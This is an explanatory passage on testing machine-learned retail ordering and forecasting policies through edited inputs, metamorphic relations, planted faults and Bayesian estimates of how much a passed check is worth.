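### When the rule may not matter

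A buyer could reasonably reply that she doesn't need to know the rule. *Formal aspects of model validity and validation in system dynamics* stresses structure for "causal-descriptive" models, which are meant to explain a system. An ordering policy only has to order well, and Barlas defines validation as building confidence in a model's usefulness for its purpose. If the orders are right wherever the chain will use the policy, the rule behind them may not matter.

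Chains already judge human buyers by their results and the reasons they give. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli notes that people explain even high-stakes decisions in everyday psychological terms, and argues that an explanation with a similar structure will often be enough to judge whether an automated decision is justified.

The reply is sound when the conditions are the same, as they would be for a chain whose only promotion is Double 11. But it is hard to know that the orders will be right "wherever the chain will use the policy". Rijsbosch (2021) describes an experiment in which neural networks classified cases well but used only four of the six conditions that determined the correct answer. Such a network is reliable except in cases where the answer depends on one of the other two.

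Some arithmetic shows how much reassurance a good record can give. Suppose a policy has handled twelve independent promotions without a failure, and the buyer had defined "failure" in advance. If the policy fails at a proportion p of promotions, the chance of twelve successes in a row is (1 − p)¹². The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

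At this level of confidence, the record therefore can't rule out a policy that fails at one promotion in five. The true failure rate may be much lower, or even zero, but a policy that fails at one promotion in ten would still have a 28% chance of passing all twelve. To lower the bound to 5%, the buyer would need 59 promotions without a failure, which would take almost ten years at six a year, and to lower it to 1% the buyer would need 299.

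Retraining makes the rule harder to identify. D'Amour and colleagues advise treating a stress test as evidence about one trained network, since another with the same design and data may behave differently. If a chain retrains every month and a half, as Alibaba aims to, and holds six promotions a year, each network will handle less than one promotion on average before it is replaced. The buyer can run each new network on past promotions in a simulator, but only promotions she kept out of its training data count as tests.

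The 22% bound also applies only to promotions of the same kind as the twelve tested. If all twelve were sales with fixed dates, a policy that had memorised the dates would pass every time, but it would then order twelve days late for a Chinese New Year on 29 January.

One sensible response is to let the policy order only for the kinds of promotion it has already handled, and to give the rest to a human buyer. The buyer then has to recognise a new kind, which can be difficult when each input looks familiar on its own. By the end of 2024, the gift-box chain's log included a 15 January and a day 14 days before the festival, but these were different days. In 2025, 15 January fell 14 days before the festival for the first time, and a check that each input was within its usual range would have found nothing unusual.

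## Changing the inputs and watching the decision

The gift-box chain's buyer can tell the festival rule from the sales rule without waiting for an unusual year. The buyer can copy the inputs from 15 January 2025, change only the festival date, and see what the policy would have ordered. This tests the dependence claim directly, which the log could not do.

### Measuring the effect of one change

She starts from a logged day and copies everything the policy received: stock, goods on order, recent sales, the date and the promotion plan. Before changing anything, she runs the policy on the copy and checks that it returns the logged order. If it doesn't, the copy lacks an input or the chain has since retrained the policy. She then changes one input, runs the policy again and records the difference. For a promotion, the effect is

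effect = f(x, promotion planned) − f(x, no promotion planned)

where f is the policy and x stands for all the other inputs. For the supermarket coffee's late-October order, the effect is 340 − 140 = 200 packs under the intended policy and 340 − 340 = 0 under the calendar policy.

Some trained policies choose at random among several likely orders, so the same inputs can produce different orders. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes this variation by always taking the most likely action.

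Orders can't fall below zero, which can hide part of the promotion's effect. The coffee's order-up-to level is 582 packs with the sale and 382 without it. If the chain has 450 packs on hand and on order, the intended policy orders 132 with the sale and none without it, so the measured effect is 132 packs instead of 200. With 600 packs, it orders nothing either way and looks like the calendar policy. The buyer should choose situations in which the policy orders something even without the promotion, or compare order-up-to levels if the policy exposes them.

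### Four changes to the gift-box policies

Suppose the large yearly order is 500 boxes, and each gift-box policy receives today's date, the number of days until the festival, and recent daily sales. On 15 January 2025, the festival is 14 days away and sales have just begun to rise. The festival rule and the sales rule therefore both place the order that day, while the date rule doesn't do so until 27 January.

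| Change to the situation of 15 January 2025 | Date rule | Festival rule | Sales rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Remove the festival | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Move the festival 19 days later, to 17 February | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Set today's date to 27 January, with 14 days still left | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Scale the last few days' sales down to their ordinary level | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Moving the festival stops only the festival rule from ordering, removing the recent rise in sales stops only the sales rule, and changing the date affects only the date rule.

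Removing the festival and moving it give the same results here, but moving it is the better test. Chinese New Year is always still ahead in mid-January, so removing it gives the policy an input it has never received. Having 33 days to go on 15 January is ordinary, and occurred in 2026. The buyer can also check that the order returns by setting the date to 3 February with 14 days left, when the festival rule should order again. A policy that stops ordering whenever the countdown is unfamiliar would pass the removal test but might fail this one.

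The date change works only because the policy receives a countdown. If it received the festival's date instead, setting today's date to 27 January would leave two days until the festival, and the festival rule would stop ordering too. The sales change also needs care, because if the buyer halved the whole sales history, sales would still start to rise on the same day and the sales rule would still order.

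### Policies that mix the rules

A trained network may well combine several cues. On 27 January 2024, for example, the date rule and the festival rule both called for 500 boxes. Three different policies could use both cues and order that amount. One adds 300 boxes for the date and 200 for the festival, another orders 500 if either cue is present, and the third orders 500 only if both are.

| Situation | Adds the cues | Either cue is enough | Needs both cues |
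|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January, 14 days left | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Date changed to 15 January | 200 | 500 | 0 |
| Countdown changed to 21 days | 300 | 500 | 0 |
| Both changed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the buyer changed only one input at a time, she would conclude that the policy in the third column uses neither cue. She also has to change both together and compare the resulting drop in the order with the sum of the two separate drops. If the effects of the cues add up, the two figures are equal (here, 300 + 200 = 500). If either cue can replace the other, the separate drops add up to less than the joint drop (here, zero). If the policy needs both cues, the separate drops add up to more (here, 1,000).

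Real responses are rarely this clean, and they differ between products. Studying one striking example is less useful than repeating the test in a few hundred situations and recording how often the effect has the right sign and size.

### One order or a whole season

The tests so far hold the stock fixed and measure only the change in today's order. But today's order also affects next week's stock, and therefore next week's order. To capture this, the buyer runs the policy through a simulator twice, with and without the promotion, and compares the orders week by week.

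In this example, the chocolates have a two-week lead time, and a one-week promotion in week 30 adds 80 boxes to sales. The table shows how much the promotion changes each order. The naive policy, in the last column, keeps its order-up-to level at 620 boxes all year.

| Week of order | Correct policy, one-step effect | Correct policy, run with only the plan changed | Correct policy, run with plan and demand changed | Naive policy, run with plan and demand changed |
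|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | +94 | +94 | +94 | 0 |
| 29 | +94 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | +94 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 31 | 0 | −94 | −14 | +80 |

The three one-step effects can't be added up, because the sum counts the same preparation three times. In weeks 29 and 30, the copied stock already includes the extra boxes from week 28, so the policy correctly cuts its order by 94 when the promotion is removed at that point.

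If the simulated customers also respond to the promotion, the correct policy's orders rise by 94 − 14 = 80 boxes over the run, which equals the extra sales. The naive policy's orders also rise by 80, because it replaces what customers bought, so we can't tell from the total whether a policy uses the plan. We can tell by changing the plan and leaving demand alone, because the naive policy's orders then stay the same.

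The two runs need the same random numbers, or the comparison will include random differences in demand. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* defines a test case as a starting state plus a key that fixes every random number in the simulator. But if the simulator draws a new delivery time whenever the policy places an order, one extra order can shift all the later draws, so the buyer should tie each draw to its date.

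A one-step test needs no simulator, so it avoids simulator error. But it can miss a feedback loop like the one in the Favorita experiment, where purchases and stock kept driving each other up after the earthquake.

### Metamorphic tests

Software testers call this kind of check metamorphic testing. Often nobody can say what a program's correct output is, a difficulty known as the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing avoids it by checking how the outputs of several related runs compare, as *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the example of a program that computes factorials. A tester who doesn't know the factorial of 21 can still check that the program's output for 21 is 21 times its output for 20.

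The known relationship is a metamorphic relation. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, write it as

if r_in(x, y), then r_out(P(x), P(y))

for all inputs x and y of a program P. For the coffee, r_in could be "y is the same as x, except that the plan also lists a sale with a lift of 200 packs". Then r_out could be "the order for y is 150 to 250 packs larger than the order for x".

An invariance test checks that the output stays the same when the input changes. For instance, replacing a word in a review with a synonym shouldn't change whether a program classifies the review as positive. CheckList (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2020) brought templates for such tests to language software, according to *ReliabilityBench* (2026). A directional test checks that the output moves in a particular direction. Gross and colleagues describe a simulated spaceship that should use more thrust to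 land when gravity increases.

Both kinds can be used on an ordering policy. Renumbering a product in the database should not change the policy's order for it. Maggiar and colleagues note that in the simplest inventory model, the order-up-to level should rise with the selling price and fall as the purchase cost rises.

Gross and colleagues stress that these relations are "necessary, but not sufficient" for correctness. They also warn that many relations reveal few faults because they concern trivial properties or allow too much. "Adding a promotion must not reduce the order" is one of these weak relations. The calendar policy satisfies it even though adding a promotion doesn't change its order at all, and so does a policy that orders the same amount every week.

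### Finding mistakes without knowing the best decision

When a policy does badly in a simulated run, the situation may have been hopeless. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, aimed to separate such cases from real mistakes. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) summarises their idea that a policy that does worse in an easier version of a situation has made a mistake in the easier version. Eniser and colleagues tested this on three simple computer games by making obstacles easier to avoid. According to the abstract published by the software-testing conference ISSTA (2022), they found true bugs, meaning failures the policy could have avoided.

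The same test works for an ordering policy. Suppose the coffee's supplier cuts its lead time from 10 days to 3. The chain orders every 7 days, so it could place each order a week later and receive the same goods on the same dates, which means the lowest achievable cost can't have risen. If the policy's average cost over many simulated runs goes up, the policy handles the shorter lead time badly. The buyer can conclude this without knowing the best order for any day.

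Eniser and colleagues designed their easier situations by hand, whereas *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* derives them automatically for planning problems whose rules are fully known. The shortcut is appealing because, as the paper explains, deciding whether a policy's choice is suboptimal is as hard as optimal planning.

Later work has extended the method to other kinds of agent:

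- *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (2025) uses detours. If an agent's direct plan takes 20 steps but its plans for going via another point take 18 in total, the direct plan wasn't the best.
- *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) describes general patterns that each cover many relations. A retailer could likewise write "a planned sale raises the order by its lift" once and apply it to every product.
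- *ReliabilityBench* compares final states instead of outputs. This suits simulated runs, in which ordering on Tuesday or on Wednesday may leave the same stock on the shelf.

Such tests still need someone who knows the field. *Learning from the Test* (2026) criticises an earlier method, Decictor, for requiring some optimal paths and specialised relations in advance, and proposes differential testing instead. In general, differential testing looks for cases where programs that do the same job give different results. A retailer could compare the new policy's decisions with those of last month's policy, though both may have the same fault if they were trained on the same data.

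### Waves of demand and the recommendations that followed

In *Closing the Loop* (2025), Jiang, Han and colleagues changed the inputs over whole simulated runs. They trained two networks together, one to order stock and one to decide how strongly to recommend each product to each customer. The simulated shop had five products and 20 customers. Recommending a product to a customer made them more willing to buy it, but the effect faded over time.

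The researchers then added regular waves to customer demand, with each product peaking at a different time. Recommendations fell after a surge in demand and rose when demand was low. In a separate experiment, they added waves to customers' willingness to buy, and the orders placed over the following lead time rose and fell with the waves.

Jiang and colleagues see both results as consistent with their theory, which covers one product over two periods. The theory predicts that, for a fixed total order, moving stock into one period raises the best level of recommendation in that period relative to the other. It also predicts that when customers become more willing to buy in one period, the best order for that period rises relative to the other.

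The orders fit the theory fairly well, but the recommendations are harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues explain that surges raise stock levels and that the network then recommends less. But their theory predicts more recommendation when stock is higher, and another of their plots shows the trained network recommending a product more when its stock is high relative to the others'. Perhaps the surges used up the stock before new deliveries came, in which case the cut in recommendations would fit the theory and only the explanation would be wrong. A one-step test could settle this by raising the stock in a copied situation, leaving recent demand unchanged, and checking whether recommendations go up or down.

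All the products' waves had the same period, so a network that follows demand half a cycle late produces the same plot as one that moves against it. Repeating the test with a longer period would help, because the same delay would no longer be half a cycle. The products also compete for customers, so a cut for one may be a response to another product's stock. The published plots show the direction of the response but give no effect size, so it is unclear how much the recommendations smoothed demand.

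### Learned orders beside the best possible ones

Maggiar and colleagues had a firmer standard for some of their policies, because inventory theory gives the exact optimum for a few simple problems. They ran one-step tests in which they fixed a product and a date, varied the stock, and recorded the order at each stock level.

In the simplest problem, goods arrive at once and unmet demand is lost. The best policy orders one unit less for every extra unit in stock until stock reaches the order-up-to level. For three randomly chosen products, the learned policy's orders formed almost perfectly straight lines with this slope. In a test on 100,000 simulated products, the learned policy earned about 0.4% less than the optimal policy, which knew each product's demand distribution. It earned the same as a benchmark that estimated the distribution from the same 32 past observations.

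The slope alone would have been weak evidence. A network trained on as few as three products produced what looked like an order-up-to policy, but not a good one. It had learned to subtract the stock from a target before it had learned a sensible target. A buyer who tests only how orders respond to stock would approve such a network.

Two other problems with known optimal policies gave similar results. In one, a chain can buy from a cheap supplier or from a more expensive one that delivers one period sooner, customers wait for out-of-stock goods, and the optimal policy uses two order-up-to levels. The learned policy came within 0.36% of the optimal reward, and its orders had nearly the same shape as the optimal ones. In the other, the chain can return stock, and the optimal policy buys up to a lower level, returns goods down to an upper level, and does nothing in between. The learned policy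 also followed this pattern in the plotted examples. Maggiar and colleagues had started the training runs with up to 20 times a product's average demand in stock, because starting with empty shelves would have given the network almost no chance to learn about returns.

For lost sales with a lead time, there is no simple optimal policy to compare with, but researchers have proved some of its properties. An extra unit in stock or on order should never increase the order, and should reduce it by at most one. The most recently ordered units should reduce it most. In symbols,

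−1 ≤ ∂q/∂y_(L−1) ≤ … ≤ ∂q/∂y_0 ≤ 0

where q is the order, L the lead time, y_0 the stock on hand and y_k the stock due in k periods. Stock on hand counts for less because customers may buy it before the new order arrives, while units that are due later are more likely to be left.

With a lead time of two periods, the learned policy sometimes broke these rules by ordering more as stock increased. It still earned 0.29% more than the better of two standard heuristics, and at a lead time of seven periods the advantage was 3.79%. The states that occurred in a simulated run clustered in one region, and training had done little to improve the network's orders outside it. Some policies for perishable goods had similar faults.

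### When the edited situation misleads

A policy can fail a test because the tester chose unrealistic inputs. With a lead time of five periods, Maggiar and colleagues varied the stock on hand and the stock due next, and set the other three deliveries to zero. A chain that orders every period would seldom have such a gap in its deliveries, and the learned policy behaved oddly more often in these states. The odd behavior is real, but it is weak evidence of how the policy handles everyday orders.

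Some inputs also have to change together. Suppose the chocolate policy receives both a promotion marker and a sales forecast. If the buyer deletes only the marker, the forecast still includes the promotion's 80 boxes. A policy that relies entirely on the forecast then orders the same amount and appears to ignore promotions. Changing only the marker tests only whether the policy uses that marker. To test whether it responds to promotions, the buyer should delete the promotion at its source and rerun the forecasting program. JD.com's network should be tested the same way, since its listed inputs don't include a promotion plan.

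Recent sales usually shouldn't change when she deletes a future promotion, because customers haven't responded to it yet. Festivals are less clear, because customers shop for them in advance. When she moved the festival to 17 February, she left sales rising 33 days before it, which is very early. The smallest change that separates two rules is usually the safest. Moving the festival four days would have separated the festival rule from the sales rule and left sales rising 18 days before it, as they do in the invented figures for 2026.

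For other edits, the buyer can search the training data for the situation most similar to the edited one. She has to compare the inputs jointly, because a combination can be new even when each input is familiar. If nothing similar exists, she should report the result separately instead of discarding it. Maggiar and colleagues found that odd orders in rarely visited states cost almost nothing while the distribution of demand stayed the same. But the policy can end up in those states if the chain grows or an earthquake hits.

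### How far a pass reaches

These tests are much faster than waiting for real promotions. In both cases, 299 successes and no failures put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 1%. At six promotions a year, the chain would need about fifty years to see 299 of them, but a computer can run 299 edited situations in minutes and repeat them whenever the chain retrains the policy.

The bound applies only to the kinds of situations she sampled. If she draws 299 at random from autumn logs and deletes a sale with a lift of 200 packs from each, the autumn policy will pass every time, but it fails if she doubles the lift or adds a sale in June. A network that also handles those cases has passed a harder test, but its response to a lift of 800 is still unknown.

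A pass therefore supports the claim that the order depends on the planned lift, but only under the conditions tested. She might report that, for groceries that arrive within two weeks and planned lifts of 50 to 400 packs, the order rises by roughly the planned lift.

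## Running the checks on models with known faults

The buyer's tests show that orders rise by roughly the planned lift. This result is stronger evidence that the policy is sound if faulty policies would rarely pass the same tests. She can check this by planting faults in policies and testing them. Using data with known effects also helps, because she can compare a policy's response with the correct one. The naive reordering policy was in effect a planted fault, and it showed that seasonal strength is a weak test.

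### Comparing with a randomised network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested explanations in a similar way. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. The researchers made maps for a trained network, replaced its learned parameters with random numbers, and made the maps again. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a lot. They also compared maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels, where a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7.

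Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps before and after the researchers randomised the network. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and needs no training. An outline of a bird looks like a good reason to answer "bird", so someone judging the maps by eye could easily trust them.

Failing this test is more informative than passing it. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that uninformative maps can easily score well. It also shows that randomising a network's upper layers tends to preserve the scale of the signals below them, so even a good explanation may change only partly.

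Comparing a trained network with a random one is useful beyond images. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that trained and random language models often received similar scores on common measures of how interpretable their internal features are. They recommend routine comparisons with randomised networks.

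### A generated chain with known effects

A random network is a crude fault. Iyer (2026), in *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting*, a single-author preprint from November, planted faults that a retailer is more likely to worry about, such as a model that ignores price. The models forecast sales and don't place orders, but merchants use their output to order stock. Each forecast consists of a baseline, which is what would sell with nothing planned, and a lift:

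stated lift = forecast with the plan − forecast with nothing planned

This is the same subtraction as in the promotion test for ordering policies.

Iyer audited two kinds of model. The first, called a world model, is a neural network that keeps a set of numbers describing each product in each store and updates them one period at a time, using the planned price and promotions. The second, LightGBM, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

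Real sales data don't show what would have sold without a promotion, so Iyer generated 260 weeks of sales for 20 products in 18 stores and chose every effect:

- A 1% temporary price cut raises sales by about 2.5% (an elasticity of −2.5), but a lasting 1% cut in the regular price raises them by only about 0.5%.
- A promotion adds 40% and a display adds 25%, with a further 15% if they coincide.
- Sales dip by 15% in the week after a planned event if nothing is planned for that week.

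Promotions accompany 60% of price cuts but occur in only 3% of other weeks, so a model has to separate the effect of a promotion from the effect of a price cut. Demand also rises and falls for reasons the models can't observe. Managers plan events at random in one version of the data, while in the other they plan more events when this hidden demand is high, as real merchants do when they expect a strong week.

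Iyer trained seven models on each version. Three were sound world models that differed only in their random seed. To make a fourth world model price-blind, Iyer shuffled each product's prices across its training weeks, so the network could learn nothing useful from them. Iyer made a fifth promotion-blind by shuffling its promotions and displays in the same way. The other two were LightGBM models, one sound and one price-blind.

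### The eight checks

Iyer set pass rules for six of the eight checks before seeing any results. "Rank agreement" in the table is a rank correlation, so it measures how closely two sets of lifts match in order and ignores how large the lifts are.

| Check | What it tests | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | The lift is zero with nothing planned, the baseline ignores the plan, and the two add up to the forecast | Every error below 0.1% of the largest forecast |
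| Randomisation | The lifts change when random numbers replace the network's parameters | Rank agreement with the original lifts below 0.5 after randomising the layer that outputs the lift |
| Seed stability | Copies trained from different seeds give similar lifts | Average rank agreement of at least 0.7 |
| Price direction | Forecasts don't fall as the price cut deepens from 0 to 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% | Fewer than 1% of steps fail |
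| Agreement with sales | Forecasts and lifts match what sold in planned weeks | Total forecast 0.8 to 1.25 times sales, and rank agreement of at least 0.3 |
| Agreement with a second model | The lifts match LightGBM's | Rank agreement of at least 0.5 |
| Measured cause | The response to a lasting price change matches a difference-in-differences estimate | None fixed in advance |
| Plan read-back | A simple formula can recover the plan from the network's internal numbers | None |

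The next table shows stated lifts divided by true lifts, so 1.00 is correct. The last column counts only the first six checks and leaves out those that don't apply to a model.

| Model | Total lift | Price part | Promotion part | Display part | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Events planned at random** | | | | | |
| Sound world models | 1.10–1.14 | 1.09–1.13 | 1.04–1.08 | 0.91–1.02 | 5 or 6 of 6 |
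| Price-blind world model | 0.73 | 0.01 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 3 of 5 |
| Promotion-blind world model | 1.10 | 1.35 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 4 of 5 |
| Sound LightGBM | 1.09 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.39 | 1 of 2 |
| Price-blind LightGBM | 0.73 | 0.00 | 1.95 | 1.41 | 1 of 2 |
| **Events planned in strong weeks** | | | | | |
| Sound world models | 1.33–1.40 | 1.22–1.27 | 1.29–1.38 | 1.81–1.93 | 5 or 6 of 6 |
| Sound LightGBM | 1.26 | 1.13 | 1.07 | 1.63 | 1 of 2 |

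### What each check caught

The price-direction check flagged all four price-blind models. A deeper price cut lowered the forecast in 27% to 50% of steps for those models, and in none for the sound world models. The check also failed both sound LightGBM models, whose forecasts fell in 7.6% and 9.9% of steps, because decision trees respond to price in uneven jumps. A threshold of 20% would have separated the price-blind models from all the others, but a threshold chosen after seeing the results needs to be confirmed on new models.

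All four price-blind models passed the check against sales. Because promotions usually come with a price cut, the models' promotion lifts included most of the effect of the cut and were about twice the true lifts. The models' forecasts in planned weeks still totaled 88% to 93% of actual sales.

The promotion-blind models had the opposite error. With events planned at random, the model's estimate of total lift was 1.10 times the truth, as accurate as a sound model's, but its estimate for the promotion was only 0.14 times the true lift. Iyer found this error by comparing the model with LightGBM separately for each lever (each part of the plan). Rank agreement on the promotion was 0.29, against 0.80 for a sound model, and on the display it was −0.17. Iyer added this comparison after seeing the first results and had no pass rule for it.

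The randomisation check also failed the promotion-blind models, but it failed some of the sound ones too. Even with every parameter randomised, a network's lifts had a rank agreement of 0.44 to 0.70 with the original lifts. The network's design guarantees this because it allows a lift only when something is planned and scales the lift to the product's sales. An ordering network that outputs inventory days would have the same problem if the buyer compared its orders in packs, because even random inventory days would give larger orders for fast-selling products.

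Both price-blind world models failed the construction check, but only because of how Iyer had planted the fault. The audit took each product's regular price from the true history, while the networks had learned regular prices from the shuffled history. A planted fault can therefore make a check look more useful than it is.

### Right weeks, wrong quantities

When managers planned events in strong weeks, the sound world models passed the checks on construction, seed stability, price direction, agreement with sales and agreement with LightGBM. But their lifts were 1.33 to 1.40 times the true lifts.

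Suppose a promotion adds 80 boxes of chocolates to a week's sales, but managers usually promote in weeks when customers would have bought 130 boxes anyway, instead of the usual 100. Promoted weeks sell 210 boxes and other weeks 100. A model that can't tell which weeks are strong learns a lift of 110, or 1.38 times the true one. Its forecast of 210 for promoted weeks is correct, so comparing forecasts with sales doesn't reveal the error in the lift. A second model trained on the same data learns the same 110, so comparing the two models doesn't reveal it either.

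Iyer's sound models even forecast more accurately when managers planned events in strong weeks, because the plan showed which weeks were strong. The overstatement also persisted in eight variants of the data, each made by changing one setting. It ranged from 1.23 to 1.42 times for the world model and from 1.16 to 1.35 times for LightGBM.

Iyer then tested two ways of using the lifts. When a planner kept the half of the planned events with the largest lifts predicted by the world models, those events captured more than 99% of the true lift in the best possible half, compared with 41% to 45% for a random half. The predicted lifts were exaggerated but still in the right order, so the exaggeration barely affected the choice of weeks.

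Ordering stock to the stated lift worked much less well. The gaps between stated and true lifts added up to 44% to 48% of the total true lift. Planning in strong weeks doesn't account for all of this error, because the figure was already 34% to 35% with random plans. Individual lifts can be well off even when their total is about right.

Whether an exaggerated lift costs money depends on how the chain uses it. A chain that orders the full forecast of 210 boxes gets the right amount in a strong week. But if a buyer already expects 130 boxes and adds the stated lift of 110, the order is 30 boxes too large. The forecast is also 30 boxes too high if the chain moves the promotion to an ordinary week.

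### The response to a lasting price change

The world models had a different problem with regular prices. The generated data contain many temporary cuts but few lasting price changes, and the models treated both much the same way. Their response to a lasting change was 4.7 to 6.5 times the true one. If the regular price rises by 10%, sales should fall by about 5%, but these models would forecast a fall of 20% to 27%. A chain that ordered stock based on these forecasts would soon run out. LightGBM, which receives each product's recent prices, came much closer, with elasticities of −0.64 and −0.70 against a true −0.5.

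Only the comparison with a price experiment revealed this error. Iyer had raised the regular price in one store of each zone and lowered it in another, then estimated the effect on sales by comparing those stores with others in the zone. With random plans, the estimate was −0.73 (95% interval −1.41 to −0.06), which excludes the world models' −2.4. When managers planned events in strong weeks, the interval was −1.90 to 0.41, which also excludes the world models' response but includes zero, so the price-blind models passed the check.

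No check in the study caught the exaggerated promotion lifts. Measuring the effect of promotions directly might have caught them, but Iyer didn't test this. A chain could measure the effect by running a promotion in randomly chosen stores.

### The checks on real sales

In *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026) had tuned both kinds of model on nine public data sets from four retailers. Six of the data sets cover product categories at Dominick's, a Chicago supermarket chain. Averaging the two models' forecasts gave the lowest error in 22 of 27 comparisons.

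Iyer then audited the tuned world models. On the Dominick's categories, a deeper price cut lowered the forecast in 29% to 83% of steps. The range was still 23% to 80% for prices in the training data, so unfamiliar prices were not the main reason. A merchant who used such a model to choose how deeply to discount would run into this fault immediately, although the models' accuracy had not revealed it.

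These failure rates are at least as high as those of the price-blind models in the generated data. But the Dominick's models do respond to price on the whole, so the same score can indicate different faults in different data.

The construction check also gave a misleading result at first. Only 5 of 48 tests passed when Iyer used one definition of "nothing planned" for all models, but all 48 passed when he used each model's own definition. Likewise, a buyer who removes a promotion from a policy's inputs should replace it with whatever the policy normally receives when there is no promotion.

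Across 703 configurations that Iyer and Dabbeeru had tried during tuning, the number of checks a model passed had no relation to its accuracy (rank correlation 0.02, 95% interval −0.02 to 0.05). A chain therefore can't assume that its most accurate model has the most sensible lifts. The true lifts are unknown here, so we can't tell whether the configurations that passed more checks had more accurate lifts.

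Real data were much less useful for measuring the effect of a lasting price change. Iyer found 38 usable episodes in which a Dominick's store kept its regular prices above or below those of nearby stores. The estimated elasticity was −0.33, and both models responded about twice as strongly. But the same calculation at placebo dates 26 weeks earlier gave −0.26, so the estimate could be mostly noise and can't show which model is closer to the truth.

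The generated data are limited in that customers never switch between products, and in each version only one or two models had each planted fault. Iyer states that the ordering test, the eight variants and the lever-by-lever comparison came after the first results.

### Planting faults in an ordering policy

An ordering policy can learn an exaggerated lift in the same way if it trains on past promotions that mostly fell in weeks when demand was already strong. Suppose the chocolate policy's input shows only that a promotion is on, not how much it should raise sales. In an ordinary week, the promotion should raise the order-up-to level from 344 boxes to 439. A policy that has learned to order for sales of 210 instead of 180 raises it to about 475. The buyer's written prediction allowed a rise of 75 to 115 boxes, so the policy fails with a rise of 131. But if she had based her prediction on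 the same past sales, she would have expected a lift of 110 and passed the policy. She therefore needs to estimate the lift from another source, ideally an experiment.

She can measure how well her other checks work as follows:

1. Train about 30 sound copies of the policy, changing only the random seed.
2. Using the same seeds, train 30 copies with the promotion plan shuffled across weeks for each product, and 30 with the calendar dates shuffled.
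3. Confirm that each copy has the intended fault.
4. Give every copy the true plan and dates, and run all the checks with thresholds fixed in advance.
5. Count the passes for each check and each fault, and count the copies that pass every check.

When she shuffles the promotion plan, she has to rebuild any sales forecast from the shuffled plan, just as she does when she edits a single situation. If the coffee's sale always falls on 11 November, a copy with a shuffled plan can learn the date instead and become the calendar policy, which is a useful fault to include in the test. A copy with shuffled dates may still handle promotions well, so she should count it as faulty only for checks on the season.

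*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) stresses that a model must verifiably pick up the rule planted in it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, selected models by how clearly they showed their planted behaviours. The buyer shouldn't confirm a fault with the check she is about to evaluate, because that check would then catch every copy by definition. She could instead simulate promotions on random dates and see whether the copy runs out of stock.

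Software engineers call this approach mutation testing. In *μPRL* (2024), Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues applied it to policies trained by reinforcement learning. They trained ten pairs of agents, each with one sound and one faulty agent, using the same seeds. A test caught a fault if the two agents' success rates differed significantly in at least half the pairs, leaving out pairs in which the faulty agent did better. They discarded faults that made no clear difference even in the training situations, and faults so severe that the faulty agent failed in over 90% of the situations the sound agent handled.

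They then compared easy tests, made of situations the sound agent handled confidently, with difficult tests, designed to provoke failures. In a spacecraft-landing game, with one of the two training methods, the easy tests caught 8% of the faults on average and the difficult tests caught 73%. In a simpler game, the figures were 66% and 71%. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) similarly found that changing an agent's environment exposed faults that the training environment didn't. For a retailer, an ordinary week is an easy test, and an unusually deep discount or a promotion at a new time of year is a difficult one.

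### How much a pass should change the buyer's mind

Once she has counted the passes, the buyer can work out what a pass is worth with Bayes' rule. If p is her initial probability that the policy is sound, s is the share of sound policies that pass and f is the share of faulty ones that pass, then

probability of sound after a pass = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose she starts at 50%.

| Sound policies that pass | Faulty policies that pass | Probability of sound after a pass | After a failure |
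|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| 95% | 10% | 90% | 5% |
| 75% | 5% | 94% | 21% |

Passing a check barely changes her view of a policy if 80% of faulty policies also pass, even if nearly every sound policy does. The last row resembles the price-direction check, which some sound models fail. Passing that check is strong evidence that a policy is sound, but after a failure she should look for the cause before rejecting the policy.

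If sound and faulty policies pass a check equally often, a pass is no evidence that a policy is sound. Kane and colleagues tried ten ways of provoking hidden behaviours in language models, and the behaviours appeared about as often in models without them as in models with them.

More checks help only if they catch different faulty policies. Passing five independent checks like the one in the first row would raise the probability from 50% to 70%. If the same faulty policies pass all five, the probability rises only to 54%, the same as after one check. So she should count how many faulty copies pass every check.

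Retraining a policy until it passes also weakens the evidence. If a faulty policy has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five independent faulty versions passes is 41%. A pass then raises the probability that the policy is sound to only about 70%, instead of 90%.

She also needs enough copies to estimate the pass rates. The price-direction check caught all four price-blind models, but with only four, the 95% upper bound on the share that would pass is 53%. The wide gap between their scores and the 1% threshold is better evidence than the count. If she tests ten faulty copies and the check catches them all, the bound is 26%. To bring it below 10%, she needs 29 copies, all caught. For more than 30 trials, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, gives an upper bound of about 3/n when an event never occurs in n trials. JD.com's network trains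 in a few hours, so a retailer with a similar network could train 29 copies in about a week on a single graphics processor.

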